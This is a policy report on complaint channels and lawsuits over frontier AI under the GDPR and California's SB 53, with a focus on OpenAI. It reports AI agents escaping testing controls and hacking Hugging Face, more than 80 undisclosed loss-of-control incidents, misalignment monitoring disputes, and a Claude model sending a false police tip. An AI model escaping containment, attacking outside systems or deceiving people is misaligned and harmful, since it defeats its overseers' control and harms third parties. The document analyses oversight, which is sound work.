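The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives complainants a stronger position. Anyone who believes a company has mishandled their personal data can complain to a national data protection authority. Under Article 78, the complainant can take the authority to court if it does not handle the complaint, or does not report on the complaint's progress or outcome within three months. A non-profit organisation can act on the complainant's behalf.

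Anyone who sued the Commission for ignoring a letter about an AI model would probably fail the individual concern test, which keeps almost all environmental NGOs out of the EU courts.

noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has used the GDPR against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said that it could not correct the data, according to Foo, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*. noyb asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI processes personal data and ensures that it is accurate.

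The second, more serious complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his home town and the real number and gender of his children. *AI hallucinations* (2025), published by noyb, recounts that the group asked the Norwegian authority in March 2025 to order OpenAI to delete the story and adjust its model, and suggested a fine. By then ChatGPT had stopped repeating the accusation because it could now search the web, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

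Neither authority appears to have published a decision, more than two and a half years after the Austrian complaint and 20 months after the Norwegian one. This may be partly because OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in February 2024. The GDPR generally puts the authority of the country where a company has its main EU base in charge of cross-border cases. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's move may have absorbed or frozen several national investigations, though it does not say that noyb's cases were among them. The Norwegian complaint, noyb (2025), names OpenAI's San Francisco company as the respondent, perhaps to keep the case out of Ireland.

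Other complainants have also had little success. The French authority received at least five complaints about ChatGPT, and a security researcher complained to the Polish authority about invented biographical details. Only Italy reached a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, a €15 million fine in late 2024 that a court in Rome annulled in March 2026. The right to sue an inactive authority has not been enough to produce quick decisions.

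After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check, and a way for people to opt out of having their data used for training, all within weeks. Suspending a product may achieve more in a month than a fine does after years of litigation. The Commission can similarly keep a model off the market.

### Should the public be able to use the model channel?

The best reason to open the downstream channel to everyone is that its current users have little incentive to report a severe risk. PPC Land points out that a company filing against its own supplier must give its name, that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing the case, and that the supplier may be able to read it. The procedural rules limit the supplier's access and protect business secrets, but they do not guarantee that the complainant's identity will stay hidden from the supplier.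 Most firms that build on a model also need good documentation from its provider more than proof that the provider tested the model for biological weapons risks, and the people with the strongest interest in that test cannot file a complaint.

The Commission calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution to an effective enforcement of the AI Act". It says this about AI systems, but the argument is at least as strong for models, where one missed evaluation could affect far more people. A researcher would need only enough evidence to justify a request for information, because the Office can obtain the records that outside complainants lack.

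One reason for caution is that the public cannot see most breaches of Article 55, so many complaints would be guesses based on a company's silence or a chatbot's strange answer. If complaints from individuals to the AI Office surged as they did at the OECD's contact points in 2025, the Office's specialists might have to sort weak complaints instead of evaluating models. The Commission could also reasonably argue that an expert panel and anonymous insiders are better placed than the public to spot a dangerous model.

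These objections are better reasons for a high standard of evidence than for the present rule. Downstream providers already have to submit a reasoned complaint with enough information to assess it, and the Office could ask the same of an NGO. A wider right to complain would not force the Office to investigate every complaint, since it has no such duty towards downstream providers now. The extra work would mostly be reading complaints and rejecting the poor ones, which the Office already does for complaints about AI systems.

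Outsiders cannot easily tell how much people use the existing channels. The Commission handles complaints in confidence, and its instructions do not mention publishing the number of complaints or their outcomes. The Aarhus committee, the Inspection Panel and the OECD's contact points all publish information about their cases, so outsiders can see that these bodies are slow. Without similar figures from the AI Office, outsiders will not be able to tell whether downstream providers ever complain about systemic risk.

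## The allegation that OpenAI broke its own safety framework under California law

California's channel for public reports covers serious incidents, not violations of safety frameworks, so it is of little use to someone who thinks a developer has skipped a safeguard when nobody has been hurt yet. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, was in this position in February 2026 when it accused OpenAI of breaking California law.

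### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or intend to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests as of that month.

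The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

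The company decides what to promise in its framework. It must describe its approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the risks of using a model internally, but the law does not specify how strict the safeguards must be. The company can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of what it did to follow the framework.

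SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework. Good faith is a defence if the statement was reasonable at the time. This defence covers only statements, so a company that breaks its framework through an honest misreading has no equivalent protection, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below what the EU can impose, and only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a blogger's review of the disputed model, argues that the fines are too small to matter. Mowshowitz says he would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid them.

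### What the public can report

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, runs the reporting portal. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public and developers can use the portal to report critical safety incidents confidentially. They must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. They do not need to have been harmed themselves.

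The Office must review incident reports from developers, but only "may" review reports from the public. It does not have to reply, investigate or explain a decision to do nothing. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office must publish anonymised information every year about the incidents it has reviewed, so it need not count public reports it chose not to review.

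The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

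Breaking a framework without causing harm is not in itself a critical safety incident. Three of the four definitions require actual harm. The fourth does not, but it requires a model to have deceived its developer, and a company can leave out a safeguard without that happening. If a model did deceive its developer because a safeguard was missing, a member of the public could report the deception, but would probably learn of it only from the company or a leak.

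Legislators narrowed the definition shortly before passing the bill. Their amendments added a requirement of death or bodily injury to the parts on model weights and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary of the final text. Without those amendments, a model that escaped but injured nobody could have met the definition.

Under current law, the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not trigger California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, in the final days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to cover conduct that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information. This change would let the public report more incidents, but they still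 couldn't report a developer for skipping a safeguard.

OpenAI's employees are better placed than the public to report a violation. LawAI explains that California law protects any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected violation of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These protections do not extend to contractors, who often test models for safety. Members of the public can write to the Attorney General if they think a developer has broken its framework, but SB 53 gives them no right to an answer.

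### The missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity risk, according to the release's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A High model can, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests. The company could not rule out the capability, so it chose the higher rating as a precaution.

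OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists safeguards for each risk rating. For a model rated High for cybersecurity risk, these include safeguards "against misalignment" whenever OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and might deceive staff, sabotage research or hide its abilities. Separate safeguards cover misuse by hackers.

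The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by deploying GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of the law.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the factual basis for the allegation. It wrote in its system card that it had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but asynchronously rather than in real time. By the company's own account, this monitoring did not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the document in which OpenAI shows that its protections are adequate. The remaining dispute was mainly about whether the framework required better safeguards.

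OpenAI denied the allegation. In the system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in testing, that internal experts agreed, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

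The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rules really were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

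Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI safety advocacy group Encode, also rejected OpenAI's explanation. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," Calvin wrote after reading the documents. Calvin thought the company was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time.

### Whether the wording was ambiguous

The framework sets out its rules in a table, with one column for the harm a model might cause and another for the safeguards OpenAI requires. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the harm column, where it introduces the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's own controls, such as the isolated environments it runs in. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy.

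The literal reading favours the Midas Project. If OpenAI had wanted to make autonomy a condition, it could have put it next to the safeguard. At least one outside reader had understood the rule similarly before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI's reading has some basis, however. The misalignment safeguards address a danger that the table links to autonomy, so it would make some sense to require them only for autonomous models. A second table gives this reading some support. For models that have long-range autonomy and are rated High in any main category, it lists requiring a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response. If a High cybersecurity rating were always enough to require the safeguards, that response would add little for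 cybersecurity. But it would still add something for biological risk, where the first table requires no misalignment safeguards, so the two tables do not contradict each other when read literally.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed good grounds for deciding that the model was not autonomous enough. The system card says that OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also says that a US government testing centre found the model was still making progress on hard cybersecurity problems after tens of hours. That result is a reason to doubt OpenAI's decision, though it does not prove that the model could carry out an attack on its own.

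OpenAI treated doubt about cybersecurity as a reason for caution, but not doubt about autonomy. Mowshowitz argues that if the company could not rule out a High level of autonomy, it should have assumed that level. His argument is the strongest point against OpenAI because it does not depend on who is right about the table.

The Attorney General would also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 made binding. Nolan treated its commitments as binding in a February article but called the framework voluntary in a July one. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The company did not publicly argue in February that the Preparedness Framework fell outside the law, but it might do so in court.

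### The Attorney General's response

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety. It would not comment on potential or ongoing investigations, "even to confirm or deny" them. Ten months later, it appears to have announced no decision on the allegation. The office may have found no violation, may still be investigating, or may never have opened an investigation.

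The dispute resurfaced after the Hugging Face hack. The models involved reportedly operated independently for days, so they seemed to have the autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quoted Johnston asking, "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI said it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report.

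In September the Midas Project again accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI says in its new Frontier Governance Framework that it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and give the model a tier from one to three for each kind. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to the risk findings it publishes with its models.

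This allegation is easier to check than the first. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them but did not publish them, it may have violated SB 53's separate requirement to publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI could answer that its published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework were enough, but the Midas Project points out that those evaluations do not assess loss of control.

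California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to its press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quoted Bonta as "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In November the office sued OpenAI over the hack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law at the top.

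### What a duty to answer would have changed

A duty to examine the Midas Project's complaint would have meant that someone had to decide whether OpenAI's framework required the safeguards in February, and publish the reasons. The Attorney General would still not have had to sue. A reviewer could have interpreted the framework's wording from public documents in a few weeks, but would also have needed OpenAI's test results and its internal experts' reasoning to decide whether the company had good grounds for ruling out long-range autonomy.

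If the reviewer had agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI would have faced pressure to add the safeguards or openly weaken its framework and justify the change. A decision in OpenAI's favor would have cleared the company of the allegation and produced an official reading that the safeguards were required once a model showed long-range autonomy. Outsiders could then have asked about autonomy at every later release.

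The hack came five months after the complaint. Answering the complaint in the spring might not have prevented the hack, because different models were involved and OpenAI's test environment had flaws nobody had found. But the disputed safeguards were supposed to catch models that misbehave inside the company. OpenAI has since begun monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and the monitoring can interrupt risky activity. This is closer to what the Midas Project wanted in February, though the hack is more likely than the complaint to have prompted the change.

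Prosecutors have good reasons to stay silent. Confirming an investigation can damage a company that turns out to be innocent, and publishing an early view of the evidence can weaken a later lawsuit. These reasons apply less to a reviewer who cannot impose penalties. In this case, the allegation and OpenAI's defence were already public, so an answer would have done little to reveal that a dispute existed.

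A more serious objection is that complaints would fall mainly on the companies with the clearest promises. Mowshowitz observes that SB 53 punishes OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not having met it. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published a specific rule and then described its monitoring candidly. If more complaints led to formal reviews, developers would have a stronger incentive to write vague frameworks, unless the law also set minimum standards for their contents.

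The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies write largely inadequate standards and then judge their own compliance with them. The group says that companies tend not to keep commitments that would delay a release. It campaigns on this issue, but its criticism fits the February case, in which OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that it had complied.

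### EyesOnOpenAI's petitions

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 civic groups, also pressed the Attorney General to investigate OpenAI's plan to become a conventional for-profit company, relying on charity law instead of SB 53. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the Attorney General oversees how charities in California use their assets.

The California Attorney General's office spent a year and a half investigating and negotiating. In October 2025 it agreed to let OpenAI restructure, with the nonprofit still in control. Its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that the concessions protected charitable assets and ensured that OpenAI would prioritise safety. The coalition says it helped drive the investigation, which is plausible, though the office would probably have examined such a large transaction anyway.

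In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked the Attorney General to revisit the agreement. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) says that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had raised doubts about conflicts of interest, the accounting for charitable assets and the board's independence from Microsoft. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and it wanted the Attorney General to check whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments under the agreement.

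The Attorney General does not appear to have reopened the agreement. In October critics published *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. For example, the agreement required the nonprofit to add one director who did not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit did so about six weeks before the deadline, and nine of its eleven directors still sat on both boards.

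The coalition had more influence in 2025 because OpenAI wanted the Attorney General's approval and the office could withhold it. By May 2026, OpenAI had that approval. The Midas Project never had this advantage because developers don't need the state's permission to release a model. Neither group had a legal right to make the office examine the group's evidence or explain a decision not to act.

### New York and Illinois

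Two other states have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. Faster reporting helps the state more than the public, because the public would still depend on the authorities or the company to learn what happened.

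Illinois's SB 315 will also require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have examined the missing safeguards without waiting for a complaint or an injury. But an annual audit might come many months after a model's release, and the auditor might not check the rule that worries outsiders.

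Neither law appears to give the public a right to have a complaint investigated. The Illinois audits could still make outside complaints better informed if developers have to publish enough of the results. A group like the Midas Project could then compare an auditor's account of the safeguards with the company's promises, instead of relying on what the company chose to disclose.

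## The lawsuits of November 2026 and what courts can do that complaint bodies cannot

An outsider who cannot make a regulator act can sometimes sue the developer instead. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued five groups of AI companies in San Francisco, and four days later California sued OpenAI in the same court. Both suits rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. No judge appears to have ruled on either suit yet, so the claims about the companies' conduct are still allegations.

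### A request to freeze development

Four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI entities. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful: having AI systems improve themselves recursively, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

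The plaintiffs want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The other would stop them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

Much of the case relies on the companies' own statements. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite a warning in a document from Anthropic's stock-market listing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements show that the companies take the risk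 seriously, but a judge would still have to find an unlawful or unfair business practice.

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health and enjoyment. They cite future dangers and recent incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Under their theory, the five practices would be unlawful even if every developer had fully followed its safety framework. They are asking the court to decide whether anyone should build these systems, a much broader question than whether a company kept its promises.

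Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report.

### What a private plaintiff must have lost

Until 2004 anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, even if the business practice they challenged had not injured them. Critics said lawyers used this right to bring frivolous cases against small businesses, and the state's voters restricted it. A private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property as a result of" the practice. The amount can be tiny, but the loss must be economic, so a fear of dying in an AI catastrophe is not enough.

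The nonprofits' best precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that diverted staff time can count as lost money. The association, which represents doctors, sued the insurer Aetna over a policy that discouraged referrals to doctors outside its network. The policy had not cost the association any fees or sales, but its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours advising doctors, dealing with Aetna and writing to regulators. Under the ruling, the organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the time must be separate from work on the lawsuit. The organisation cannot rely on its members' losses.

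The nonprofits seem to have had this rule in mind, since they say Irreplaceable shifted resources from other work to address AI risks. The companies will probably dispute whether AI threatened a mission Irreplaceable already had, and whether Irreplaceable spent those resources on work other than preparing the suit.

The injury must also be actual or imminent. In July 2026 a federal court in California considered a complaint that Google's Gemini "could have" gleaned sensitive facts from users' private messages. The court ruled that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do, according to the legal site Inside Class Actions. That ruling does not bind the state court, but California borrowed its injury requirement from federal law. Irreplaceable can answer that it has already spent the resources. The nonprofits might therefore get into court because of what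 they spent on staff, though their aim is to prevent the death of everyone.

The university researcher who complained about Anthropic's missing Risk Report would probably fail this test. A customer who subscribed to Claude because of Anthropic's safety promises might do better. Evans cites an earlier case in which people bought locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." The locks worked, but the buyers had lost money because they would not have paid the same price for a correctly labelled lock. The Claude customer could try a similar argument. The Midas Project could try to use the rule on staff time, since it was already monitoring AI companies before it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

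### From the Hugging Face break-in to the state's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California says around 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents also compromised part of its own research infrastructure, but said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its services.

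State officials reacted within weeks. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama, a member of the coalition, announced on 24 August that it had issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November. A public attack on a well-known company had led to a lawsuit in four months, while the Midas Project's allegation from February still has no public answer.

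California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without the safeguards it gives to public models, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its internal policies. A compliance review would examine similar questions, but under the Unfair Competition Law, a company's failure to follow its policies matters mainly as evidence that it deceived people or acted unfairly.

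The caption of the state's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, and Xinhua's account of the claims does not mention SB 53 either. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff base a claim on a violation of another law. But the hack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, so an older and more general law probably gave the state an easier case.

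The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to repay money and give up profits gained through the violations, and it wants each of the two OpenAI entities it sued to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The state could seek far more by counting every customer whom OpenAI allegedly misled. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

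OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, as Wells reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026). In its 26 August report on the incident, OpenAI promised more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. OpenAI had not commented on that accusation when Johnson (2026) published *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

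### What outsiders noticed and what they missed

OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. By then the threat was contained and the FBI knew about it, according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This supports a public complaint trigger, because the affected outsider noticed what the company running the experiment had missed.

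Hugging Face was unusually well placed, though. As a technology company, it could recognise an attack on its own systems and contact OpenAI directly, so it did not need a complaint body to raise the alarm. A reviewer might have been more useful before the attack, when the Midas Project was questioning OpenAI's monitoring, or afterwards, to establish why that monitoring had failed.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27 incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. But if the counts are comparable, the public did not know about roughly two-thirds of the incidents and could not have complained about them. The state says its own investigators have not received detailed information about all the incidents.

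Sometimes an outsider has the evidence without recognising it. In July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and it took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident. The police called this delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, both from October 2026. The police could have complained about a false tip in July, but they presumably had no reason to connect it with Anthropic. A duty on developers to notify affected people quickly would have been more useful to them than a right to complain.

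### Evidence and orders

The Aarhus committee and the OECD's contact points cannot compel evidence, and the Inspection Panel depends on the World Bank's own rules for access. California could issue subpoenas, and its investigation found about three times as many incidents as the public count.

The state did not get everything it wanted from its subpoenas. It alleges that OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order fuller answers and to punish a refusal. Private plaintiffs can also demand documents during a lawsuit, and other people can use what they find. EyesOnOpenAI's petition in May, for example, drew on evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit.

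A complaint body could have as much power as a court to get information from a developer. The European Commission can already demand a developer's records and fine it for misleading answers. Lawmakers could give a complaint body similar powers, although the developer would probably want a right to challenge the body's demands in court.

Courts can also order a company to stop what it is doing, which the Inspection Panel and the contact points cannot. The nonprofits' proposed orders would apply to five competing groups at once, which matters because, the nonprofits argue, competition pushes each firm towards more capable AI. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down take a legal risk, and a separate lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally making such an agreement. A court order would give the five groups a lawful reason to stop together, but it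 would not bind developers outside the case, including most of those abroad.

A judge may well hesitate to freeze much of an industry under a general law on business practices. Such an order would also be hard to apply, because if a new model were better at mathematics but worse at writing software, the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable" than the old one. California's request is easier to grant, because a court could require particular safeguards during testing without stopping development.

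Other states have asked for orders between these extremes. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. If the judge agreed, the overseer could resemble a compliance reviewer whose conclusions a court could enforce. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

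After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it could add safeguards. It resumed training on 1 October. The pause also followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, so the lawsuit may not have caused it.

### Cost, delay and access

A lawsuit is expensive even for a plaintiff who wins. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can get an order against the company and recover money it took from them, but they cannot get damages. The law does not make the company pay their lawyers, although other California rules sometimes do. The nonprofits have lawyers from at least three organisations. Filing a complaint with an OECD contact point is free and does not require a lawyer.

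Courts can also be slower than any of the complaint bodies. The California Medical Association learned of Aetna's policy in 2010 and sued in 2012. In July 2023 the Supreme Court decided only that the association had enough evidence of a loss for the case to continue, and expressed no view on whether the policy was lawful. The OECD's contact points took an average of 29 months to conclude a case in 2025. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner than a final one, but Florida had already waited more than a month for a decision on its request.

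The state does not have to show that it lost money, so it avoids the dispute over standing that the nonprofits face. But only officials can decide to bring such a case. Courts can compel a developer to act, but they will not hear most of the people who might notice a breach. The Aarhus committee accepts complaints from anyone and has no power to compel a government to do anything.

Complaints about broken voluntary promises are also easier to bring to a complaint body than to a court. On 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to commission outside safety checks and track risks while training and deploying models. EconoTimes notes that the accord sets no mandatory timeline or sanction. If a company signed and then commissioned no checks, a court might have no grounds to intervene unless the company had misled people about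 it. A complaint body with the right remit could ask the company whether it had commissioned the checks and publish the answer.

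## Abuse, overload and reprisals

A complaint body that is free and open to almost anyone will receive complaints it cannot use. Only a few of these are abuse, such as when a company makes a false allegation to delay a competitor. Others are sincere complaints sent to the wrong body, or valid complaints that thousands of customers file in the same month. The organisation under review may also retaliate by suing or sacking the complainant. A rule that solves one of these problems can make another worse. For example, requiring complainants to give their names discourages fake complaints but makes reprisals easier.

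### Complaints in bad faith

The Aarhus rules exclude complaints that abuse the right to complain or are manifestly unreasonable, but they define neither term. The Committee came closest to defining abuse in 2011, and its main example concerned the volume of material rather than dishonesty. A few participants had sent it huge amounts of disorganised material, and it warned that this could amount to an abuse of the right because it seriously obstructed the Committee's work (Andrusevych and Kern, 2016, *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*). The Committee also decided that its chair could refuse to process such material.

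The collection is a selection of decisions up to 2014. It includes no rejections for abuse of the right and two for being manifestly unreasonable, though there may have been more. Neither complainant was obviously acting in bad faith. One was a Hungarian town that objected to a waste incinerator just across the Austrian border. The Committee decided that the town had been able to submit all its comments to the Austrian authorities and had not shown that they ignored its objections.

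The other complainant was a woman challenging a coal mine in Wales. She alleged that the local council had harassed her by going to court to stop her getting legal aid. The Committee rejected the complaint, and its chair explained that she had eventually received the aid. Within hours she wrote that the authorities had since withdrawn it and that she was appealing. The Committee stood by its decision and said that other parts of her complaint were also unreasonable, such as blaming the government for a mining company's press release.

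Governments have an incentive to stretch these terms. In 2026 someone complained that a Scottish council had approved an electricity substation after hearing from only two of the 860 objectors. According to Landmark Chambers, the UK called the complaint manifestly unreasonable because the complainant had not used domestic remedies. Decision I/7 covers domestic remedies in a separate, softer rule, so the UK applied a label meant for hopeless complaints to one that might only have been premature.

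The World Bank's Inspection Panel rejects complaints that are frivolous or absurd. Accountability Console marks ten of the Panel's cases as not registered but does not give the reasons, so any of them could have been frivolous or about the wrong institution. It also lists the nine complaints about the Polish flood-protection project, which arrived between June and October 2019 and all closed without outputs. These could be a campaign to wear the Panel down, or they could come from nine groups of residents with similar worries.

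National Contact Points ask whether the issue in a complaint is bona fide, meaning genuine. The OECD reports how many cases they rejected in 2025 but not how many failed this test. None of these publications counts bad-faith complaints, so there is little evidence on whether they are common or rare.

Two members of the French parliament made the complaint about Shein. They may have wanted publicity as well as a result, and French clothing retailers stood to benefit from it. The French contact point nevertheless found that Shein had failed to observe several parts of the Guidelines. None of the OECD's examples from that year is a complaint by a competitor. If a rival developer complained about OpenAI, the rival's motive would justify checking its evidence carefully, but not ignoring a test that OpenAI had skipped.

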